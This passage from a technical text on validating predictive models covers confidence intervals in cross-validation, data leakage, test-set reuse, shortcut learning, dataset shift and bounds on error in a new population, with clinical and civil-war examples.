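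A more practical problem is that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. They are calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the n losses by √n, which assumes that the losses are independent. They aren't, because each case is used for testing in one round and for training in the others. Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. For a measured error of 25%, the interval would need to be ±12 percentage points instead of ±7.5.

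Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random splits and measure how much the estimates vary. They call their method "nested cross-validation", the same name as the tuning procedure, but it corrects the width of the confidence interval and does not involve tuning.

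### Leakage

All these procedures assume that the test cases are new to the model. Leakage violates this assumption. It occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into the training or the inputs, and it makes performance look better than it is.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields, and counts 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's web page of the same name, last updated in May 2024, includes 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of papers with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. These figures don't show how common leakage is in general, since the list contains only fields where somebody looked for it and found it. Kapoor and Narayanan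 regard their count as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Processing data before splitting them can let test cases influence the training data. For example, many datasets have gaps, which researchers fill with estimates based on the other values. If they do this before the split, or for both parts together, values from each part affect the estimates in the other. Choosing predictors on the full dataset has a similar effect. So does copying rare cases to balance the classes before the split, because copies of the same patient's record can end up in both parts.

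Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed a well-known random forest that Muchlinski and colleagues published in 2016 to predict the outbreak of civil wars. Over 95% of the values in its test set were missing. The software that filled them in used the training and test data together, including the outcome (war or peace), so the filled-in values partly reflected the outcome the model was meant to predict. The random forest's reported AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.69 to 0.90 for three older models based on logistic regression, the type of formula behind the thrombosis score. After Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using only the training data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.64 and the best older model had 0.68.

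Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any estimate, so the 0.64 is not a reliable measure of how predictable civil war is. A second reanalysis is more informative because only 19% of the test values were missing. In it, the AUC of a newer random forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while that of an older logistic regression model rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Kapoor and Narayanan could check the code and data of 12 civil-war papers. Four of them claimed that complex models were clearly better, and only those four had leakage, which nobody could have found by reading the papers.

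A simple way to check for leakage is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases before the first processing step and rerun everything. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the predictors and the outcomes, so the AUC, averaged over several shuffles, should be close to 0.5. If it stays well above that, some step is leaking information about the test outcomes into the model. Splitting the data first and fitting every processing step on the training part alone prevents this. In cross-validation, that means refitting every step in each round.

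Suppose a dataset contains ten scans from each of 100 patients, and developers put a random 20% of the scans in the test set. Almost every test scan will have others from the same patient in the training set, so the model can do well by recognising patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that made this mistake when predicting gene mutations from images of tissue, although its claim was about new patients. The same problem can occur when proteins from one family are in both the training and test sets.

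This leak shows up as a drop in performance when developers split the data by patient, assigning all of a person's records to the same part. This method, which prevents the leak, is known as grouped or block cross-validation. Leaving out whole hospitals extends the principle and also tests stability. The split should match the claim being made about the model, so the same people can legitimately appear in both the training and test data if the model will be used only on people already in the training data, for example to predict a known patient's next seizure.

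Some models use predictors recorded after the outcome. One model for predicting high blood pressure used whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure as an input. In another of the civil-war papers, the inputs included the estimated duration of the war, which has a value only if there was a war. That paper reported an accuracy of 99.0%. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed or lagged such variables, the same method's accuracy was 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by predicting the previous year's outcome.

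The usual signs of this type of leakage are performance that seems too good for the problem and a single predictor that accounts for most of it. No way of splitting the data prevents it, because the illegitimate variable is equally informative in the training and test data. Someone who knows how the records were made has to check whether each predictor's value would exist at the moment of prediction. Dates of entry help, though hospital staff sometimes fill in or correct a field days later.

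**Future data in training.** Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the cases, so a model that predicts events in 1990 may have trained on data from 1995. Training only on earlier data and testing on later data prevents this leak, and a fall in performance under that split is evidence that the leak had inflated the shuffled result. In one civil-war reanalysis, AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple models, had an AUC of 0.82 with shuffled cross-validation and 0.77 when trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones. The best logistic regression model fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. Leakage may not explain all of AdaBoost's fall, since it also had less training data and the causes of civil war may have changed after the Cold War. A split by date cannot separate these explanations, but it does resemble how people use a forecasting model.

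Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a test set is unrepresentative, for example when the test set for an autism model leaves out borderline cases. Under the definitions used here, this is a difference between P and Q.

### Using the same test set again and again

Even an uncontaminated test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises researchers to keep it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but in practice they check the score, change the model and check again.

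In theory, the harm from reusing a test set depends on whether later models depend on earlier scores. If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 cases, then with 95% probability every measured error rate is within 2.3 percentage points of the model's true error rate. This guarantee no longer holds if the team uses each score to design the next model.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a hold-out set can inflate measured accuracy. Its experiment used 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hold-out cases. She kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too close to zero in either, then combined the 500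 that looked best in training. The accuracy on the hold-out set was over 63%. Each selected variable alone would be right on only about 50.6% of the hold-out cases, by chance, but combining 500 variables selected this way added up their small chance advantages.

Overfitting to the test set seems to be much less of a problem in real competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 classification contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. If teams had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public ones.

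In the machine learning contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, repeated submissions mostly didn't inflate scores on the public part of the test data relative to the private part, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps in the largest contests were at most about one percentage point, and not always in the direction that overfitting would produce. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps. In one of these, the public and private parts were not random halves of the same data. The other four had very small test sets, including one of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting.

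One reason may be that competing models are very similar, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes. A thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes have far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. The Kaggle teams also knew that a private test was coming, and they received only one number per submission, whereas Dwork's simulated analyst checked thousands of variables against the hold-out set one by one. A researcher with 200 test patients on her own computer and no private test has none of these protections, so the Kaggle results should not reassure her much.

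Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable hold-out, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the data. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hold-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training score and learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, she gets the hold-out score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of such corrections. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the overfitting, although the threshold meant that a reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points. When 20 of the variables carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

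The proof behind the algorithm requires far too much data to be a practical guide. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections, the formula requires a hold-out set of about 70 million cases. Dwork and colleagues used far looser settings in their experiment and say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. For most teams, it is simpler to keep a second test set and use it only once.

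### What a pass establishes

If the procedure was clean and the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, developers can expect roughly the measured performance on new cases from the same population, recorded in the same way. In the notation of the first section, R_P(f) − r is close to zero. A model that performs poorly at the hospital that supplied its data is rarely worth testing at another, and Binuya and colleagues report a consensus that checking performance on the source population is the minimum for any clinical model.

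The tests in this section check performance only on data recorded in the same way as the training data. Suppose a hospital's records miss a third of all strokes. The training and test data then contain the same error, and a model can pass every test while predicting recorded strokes instead of actual ones. More data from the same source would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong quantity. Passing these tests also does not establish the model's risk in the target population, for the reasons given in the first section.

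## Why a model that passes can fail on a new population

A model can pass every test on its source population and still perform worse on another. The difference R_Q(f) − R_P(f) may come from the people in the target population, what the model learned, or how the data are recorded. Developers can calculate some of these effects in advance, but they can detect others only after they have outcomes from the target population.

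### A different mix of cases

Suppose a model correctly reads the car number plates in 95% of daytime photos and 70% of night-time photos. If 90% of the test photos were taken in daylight, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. At a car park where 40% of photos are taken in daylight and 60% at night, the same model, with the same accuracy on each kind of photo, will have an overall accuracy of 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

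This is a covariate shift, and the reweighting described earlier predicts the 80% exactly. Reweighting works only if developers know which groups matter and have recorded them. If accuracy also depends on how dirty the camera lens is, and nobody recorded that, developers can't do the calculation.

### A different prevalence

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it doesn't flag 90% of people who don't have it. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20% have the disease, the test flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are not, so 67% of the patients it flags have the disease. If only 2% have the disease, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so 14% of the patients it flags have the disease.

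Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report an extreme case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and set its threshold at each test site to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, where 34% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, 48% of the X-rays the network flagged were positive. At the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the X-rays were positive, 1.4% of the flagged X-rays were positive.

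Prevalence accounts for most of that fall. If the network had kept its Mount Sinai specificity of 43%, about 2.0% of its alarms at the NIH would have been correct. The rest came from a drop in specificity to 17.5%. Pure label shift would not have changed specificity, but places with more disease often have different patients too. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

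### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the development data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how well networks trained at one hospital system work at others, but they also found evidence that the networks rely on shortcuts. They used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) groups, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUCs.

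| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, far above its AUC at either hospital alone. The pooled AUC can be higher because it also compares Mount Sinai patients who have pneumonia with NIH patients who don't. Pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai, so a model that recognises the hospital gets most of those comparisons right. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

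The networks could certainly have recognised the hospital. A separate network trained to do this was right about more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but covering it would have done little to hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also gave it away. When Zech and colleagues divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

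They then varied how useful the shortcut was by changing the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

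This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score, but weaker evidence that it made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images were positive and the 95% intervals for the AUCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, though those intervals overlap too. Pooling the hospitals may have improved the network while making its internal test score misleading.

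A model trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. One network could tell without error whether a scan came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41% and 33%, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. A random split puts a shortcut like this into both the training and the test data. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in the protein dataset on which BioBERT failed. A simple model based on word counts and distances agreed with the true labels about equally well in the training and test data, with kappas (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.54 and 0.55.

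Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that a network can rely on a shortcut even when the legitimate evidence is sufficient. Their standard illustration is a set of photos in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, although the animal's shape always distinguishes the two. In an experiment with the same structure, they trained a classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and added a "background" value that usually matched the class. The digits alone were enough for a perfect separation. But the more closely the background matched the class in training, the less accurate the classifier was when they reversed the match in testing.

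Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons a classifier may rely on background even when it could sort every animal by shape. First, standard training favours small weights, and sorting most animals by background, with a small correction for the few exceptions, takes smaller weights than sorting them all by shape. Second, training puts weight on the background early, because background predicts the label in most examples, and removes that weight very slowly.

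### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Large models train on far more varied data than one or two hospitals can supply, but they too sometimes seem to rely on such accidental links. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for this problem. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, took the 11,225 that GPT-4o got wrong, and kept 124 in which a misleading feature of the image seemed to cause the error. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

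The models answered between 15% and 38% of the 124 questions correctly, less than the 41% expected from guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Yang and colleagues also generated ten new images with the same misleading feature for each question, and the models scored between 23% and 51% on these.

The scores on the original 124 are low partly because of the selection process. GPT-4o had already failed all of them, and the team kept only questions where the feature lowered at least one of three models' accuracy on generated images by 30 percentage points or more. The results show that large models still use shortcuts, but not how often this causes errors in everyday use. Newer models have also replaced all 15.

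Yang and colleagues trained one model further on misleading images. Its accuracy on types of misleading features it had not seen in training rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell, which suggests that the shortcuts had helped it answer those questions.

Developers often test a model on a dataset from another source to see whether it relies on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works for models that find the answer to a question in a given passage. All the models were trained on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets, and again by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near the question's words in the passage. They measured reliance by comparing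 a model's accuracy on questions that the shortcut answers correctly with its accuracy on the rest.

If outside tests expose shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the ordinary SQuAD test scored 0.70. Three outside datasets scored slightly higher, at 0.75 or more, but SearchQA scored 0.25 and Natural Questions 0.09. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA lost about 16% of its accuracy when the SQuAD shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3% for the same model trained on SQuAD.

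The study covers one task and only shortcuts already known to researchers. Its main lesson probably holds more widely, because an outside test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues mention networks that may detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network could do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency department patients.

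### Past decisions in the data

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

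*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data from that project on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. Its model, of a type that shows the contribution of each input, also assigned lower risk to people with asthma. It had an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, the best of the five methods compared. No test on those patients could have exposed the problem, because the asthma rule predicts their outcomes correctly.

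Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that reports 8% for asthma patients is right about the past, but a hospital that sends them home because of it will see 25% of them die. The patients and their recorded inputs are the same as before. P(Y|X) has changed because the treatment has, and the data cannot reveal the 25% if hardly any asthma patients stayed at home. (The section on monitoring takes up predictions that alter outcomes.)

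Caruana (2022) points out in a lecture that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it can guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, and the model predicts this correctly.

The neural networks in the original project were more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset. The researchers rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. Caruana and colleagues suspect two more such patterns in their own model, which also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain.

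### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

In the cases so far, any model that fitted the source data well would probably have had the same flaw. Whether a model fails on a new population can also depend on luck. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

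Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photos, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

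Most of the drop was common to all the copies, since the average fell by 56 points and the copies differed by only a few points. Underspecification therefore better explains why two apparently equal models diverge than why a whole type of model does badly.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after accounting for the new camera's small sample of 287 images (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard results to choose between them.

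### A change in how the data are recorded

Sometimes the population stays the same and only the records change. Suppose a shop predicts which customers will leave. Among the 20% who bought nothing in the past three months, 40% leave, and among the other 80%, 5% leave. The average predicted risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, which matches the share of customers who leave.

The software combines a table of customers with a table of orders by matching customer numbers. When the orders table starts storing these numbers in a new format, the match fails for half of all customers, and the software records zero purchases for them. Now 60% of customers appear inactive. The model predicts a 40% risk of leaving for inactive customers and 5% for the rest, so the average predicted risk rises to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%, although only 12% of customers still leave.

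The relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed, since 17% of the customers with zero recorded purchases now leave, instead of 40%. An analyst who sees only the model's inputs would mistake this for a covariate shift in which many customers have stopped buying. Reweighting the old test results to match the new inputs would make the mistake worse, because it assumes that the 40% still holds. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) point out more generally, in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, that the distribution of inputs or outcomes alone cannot identify the source of a measurement error. The shop could find the fault by counting the customer numbers that have no match. A later section covers methods that estimate performance under such faults.

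In the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model assigned lower risk to these patients, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital lost its link to the laboratory and its computer entered zero for everyone, the model would predict lower risk for the sickest patients too.

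### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in the target. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, with risk measured as the share of wrong answers. If H is the class of models under consideration, then for every model f in H

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d + λ.

- R_P(f) is the model's error in the source population, which held-out data can estimate.
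- The divergence d measures how different the inputs are. Half of it is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target.
- λ is the error of the best joint model, meaning the model h* in H with the smallest sum of source and target errors. λ is that sum, R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*).

We can prove the bound by comparing f with h*. In the target, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. They disagree at a rate at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

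Developers can estimate d without outcomes from the target. They train a classifier to tell inputs from the two populations apart, much as Debray and colleagues did with their thrombosis samples. Strictly, the classifier must come from the set of rules that mark where two models in H disagree. If the best such classifier misclassifies 45% of the cases from each population, ½d is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. With a source error of 5% and λ = 2%, the target error is at most 17%, plus an allowance for sampling error. Finding the best classifier is usually infeasible, and a worse one makes the populations look more alike than they are.

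The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A network was able to distinguish NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly. For a class of models that includes such a network, ½d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Yet the AUC of a network trained on NIH images fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A large divergence is a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that a model will fail.

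The last term, λ, includes errors in the target, so nobody can calculate it without outcomes from the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses an artificial example to show how much this can matter. In a version with 100 patients, each has a different blood test value from 1 to 100. The 50 target patients have the odd values and are all ill, and the 50 source patients have the even values and are all healthy. H contains every rule of the form "ill if the value is below t".

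The rule that calls everyone healthy makes no errors in the source and is wrong about every patient in the target. Comparing the inputs barely reveals the problem. Any range of values contains nearly equal shares of the two populations, so ½d is only 0.02. P(Y|X) does not change either, because "odd means ill" is true in both populations. The problem appears only in λ, which is 0.98. The earlier guarantee for covariate shift does not apply because it required every kind of target case to also occur in the source.

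Real diseases do not alternate like this, but the theorem behind the example is general. Without outcomes from the target, no learning method can guarantee success from covariate shift and a small divergence alone, or from covariate shift and a small λ alone. Developers who rely on the bound therefore have to argue from knowledge of the subject that λ is small. For the X-rays, they would have to argue that the hospitals label pneumonia in the same way. Zech and colleagues report that the hospitals did not, because Mount Sinai images were labeled positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

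### Which differences permit transfer

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers usually list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a finding to another population. They propose stating these assumptions in a "selection diagram", which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a square marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it arises in the same way in both. Researchers can then use the rules of causal inference to determine whether the finding transfers and by what formula.

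They wrote about the effects of treatments. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z).

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 2 points in older people. Suppose also that 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, compared with 40% in New York. The average effect is then 7.6 points in Los Angeles and 5.2 points in New York.

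Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill does not affect recovery, but it is correlated with age, and its distribution differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are no older but acquire the skill earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged result is wrong for New York. The recorded data can look the same in both situations, so researchers need outside knowledge to tell which one holds.

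| Assumed difference between the cities | Estimate for New York |
|---|---|
| Age distribution | Los Angeles effects by age, weighted by New York's ages |
| How language skill depends on age | The Los Angeles effect, unchanged |
| How a disease marker responds to the treatment | Los Angeles effects by marker level, weighted by the marker levels that go with each treatment in New York |
| How every variable arises, including the outcome | Nothing transfers from Los Angeles |

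The third row also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the treatment people choose and the marker.

What carries over from a predictive model's test results to a new population depends on how the populations differ. If the inputs cause the outcome and only the inputs' distribution differs, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same, and developers can reweight their test results to match the new population. If a disease causes the symptoms used as inputs and only the disease's frequency differs, the distribution of symptoms given disease status, P(X|Y), stays the same, and so do the model's sensitivity and specificity. If the outcome arises differently, as when a hospital changes its policy on who gets intensive care, developers need outcomes recorded under the new policy.

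## Testing stability with the data already in hand

Before collecting new data, developers can estimate how much their model's performance would change under some kinds of shift. If their data come from several hospitals, countries or years, the differences between these are real shifts, and developers can hold out one at a time and test the model on it. If all the data come from one place, developers can reweight or alter the test cases and calculate how far performance could fall.

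### Leaving out one site at a time

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random cases, so each test part has roughly the same mix of sites as the training data. Internal-external validation holds out a whole site, which may be a hospital, region, country, study or period:

1. Build the final model on the data from all the sites.
2. Leave out one site and repeat every step of model building on the rest.
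3. Measure discrimination and calibration at the site left out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other site.
5. Combine the results in a meta-analysis, which estimates the average performance and how much it varies between sites.

The final model is fitted to data from every site, so no data are wasted. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* gives the example of ISARIC 4C, which predicts which adults with covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK, and the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in each region left out.

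Other models' performance varies far more. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy in maintenance hemodialysis* covers 328 dialysis patients at four centres. Bootstrap correction estimated an AUC of 0.70 for new patients from the same centres. When the researchers left out each centre in turn and pooled the predictions, the AUC was 0.60.

Part of that fall comes from the pooling. The AUCs within the four centres average 0.68, weighted by centre size, but the pooled AUC also compares patients from different centres, whose predictions come from different models with different calibration errors. The variation in AUC between centres, from 0.46 to 0.79, is more worrying, although some of it must be due to chance because each centre has only 70 to 100 patients.

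### The same model at home and abroad

Comparing a bootstrap result with a leave-one-site-out result mixes two effects, because both the training data and the test patients differ. Alpers and Westphal avoid this with a design they call structured nested cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out patients from its training sites and on patients from other sites.

They applied it to random forests that predict death within 14 days in the five countries with the most patients in the International Stroke Trial: the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Poland. They left out one country at a time, divided the patients from the other four into five random parts, and trained five models, each on four of the parts. They then tested each model on the remaining part (home) and on the country left out (abroad), which gave 25 paired differences across the five countries.

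On average, the AUC was 0.0116 lower abroad, with a 95% interval from 0.0506 lower to 0.0275 higher. The average hides real variation. Meta-analysts measure this with Q, the sum of the squared deviations from the average, each weighted by its precision. If only chance were at work, Q would be about one less than the number of results, here 24. It was 88.05, so the share of the variation beyond what chance would produce is

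I² = (88.05 − 24) / 88.05 = 72.7%.

Alpers and Westphal also fitted a statistical model in which the AUC rises with the logarithm of the number of training patients. With 5,000 training patients, the expected AUC is 0.782 at home (95% interval 0.730 to 0.833) and 0.772 abroad (0.665 to 0.881). The expected values differ by only 0.01, but the interval abroad is about twice as wide.

The specification for a stroke model in the second section allowed the AUC to fall by at most 0.03. The estimated fall is within that limit, but its interval extends beyond it, so by the cautious rule the claim remains unproven. More patients from the same five countries would help little, because the data cover too few countries.

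Two details of the study probably inflate its results. The researchers filled in missing values at the start, apparently before splitting the data, which is a mild form of leakage. They also used the inner splits to choose among 50 random settings of the algorithm, so the home scores may be too high. With thousands of patients, both effects should be small.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of transfer. The average difference was close to zero when the test patients came from the following year but not from another country, and a few hundredths when they came from both another country and the following year. Performance did not always drop with other selections of countries or with a second algorithm, so the stroke data do not support a general figure for how much performance drops when a model is used in another country.

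### Why the spread matters more than the mean

At a hospital in a sixth country, the model's AUC may be far from the average. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) shows how far. The data covered 11,931 patients from 14 studies of bleeding from a burst aneurysm, a weak spot in a brain artery. The study's model predicts whether a patient will recover well. Its AUC was 0.77 after bootstrap correction and averaged only slightly less, 0.74, in the studies left out.

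In the individual studies, however, the AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.84, and I² was 92%. A rough calculation from the reported confidence interval suggests that the AUC in a fifteenth study could lie between about 0.6 and 0.9. A team that validated the model on just one of these studies could have judged it excellent or useless, depending on which study it used.

The 0.52 came from a trial called IMASH, where the predictors seem to have carried little information. The trial had not recorded the size or position of the aneurysms, and the calibration slope was 0.10, where 1 is ideal and 0 means that predictions have no relation to outcomes. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the 0.52 to the trial's mix of patients, but they also calculated that the model would have reached 0.78 on those patients if its predicted risks had been correct, so the mix did not prevent a higher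 value.

A model can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports an I² of 0% for the AUC across hospitals but 83.4% for calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed frequency. At a new hospital, such a model might rank pregnancies correctly but give risks that are too high or too low on average. One small hospital caused most of the variation in calibration, so the evidence for instability is weak.

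I² is the percentage of the variation in results between sites that is not due to chance, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary. In very large samples, so little of the variation is due to chance that trivial differences between sites can produce an I² of 90%. Developers should therefore report the range of results alongside I².

A model can have a small spread and still perform poorly everywhere. For example, a model that gives every patient the same predicted risk has an AUC of 0.5 at every hospital. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move, therefore gives each model two scores. The quality score compares the model with a naive baseline, and the stability score compares the model's performance under shift with its performance without shift.

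### The worst part of the population

Leaving out sites tests only the differences between those sites, and a team with data from one hospital can't do it. A team that knows which shift to expect can reweight its test results, as in the number-plate example. Otherwise, it can look for the part of its own population where the model performs worst.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user decide which aspects of the data may shift. The user divides the variables into three sets:

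- Z, the immutable variables, whose distribution stays fixed;
- W, the mutable variables, whose distribution given Z may change;
- V, everything else, which keeps its relation to W and Z.

The joint distribution is P(V|W, Z) P(W|Z) P(Z), and only the middle factor changes. The user also chooses a share of the population, 1 − α. The worst-case risk is the highest average loss in any subpopulation of that size selected on W and Z alone:

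worst-case risk = max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α.

Here μ(W, Z) is the average loss among cases with the same W and Z, and h is the fraction of those cases included in the subpopulation. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same as in the full population.

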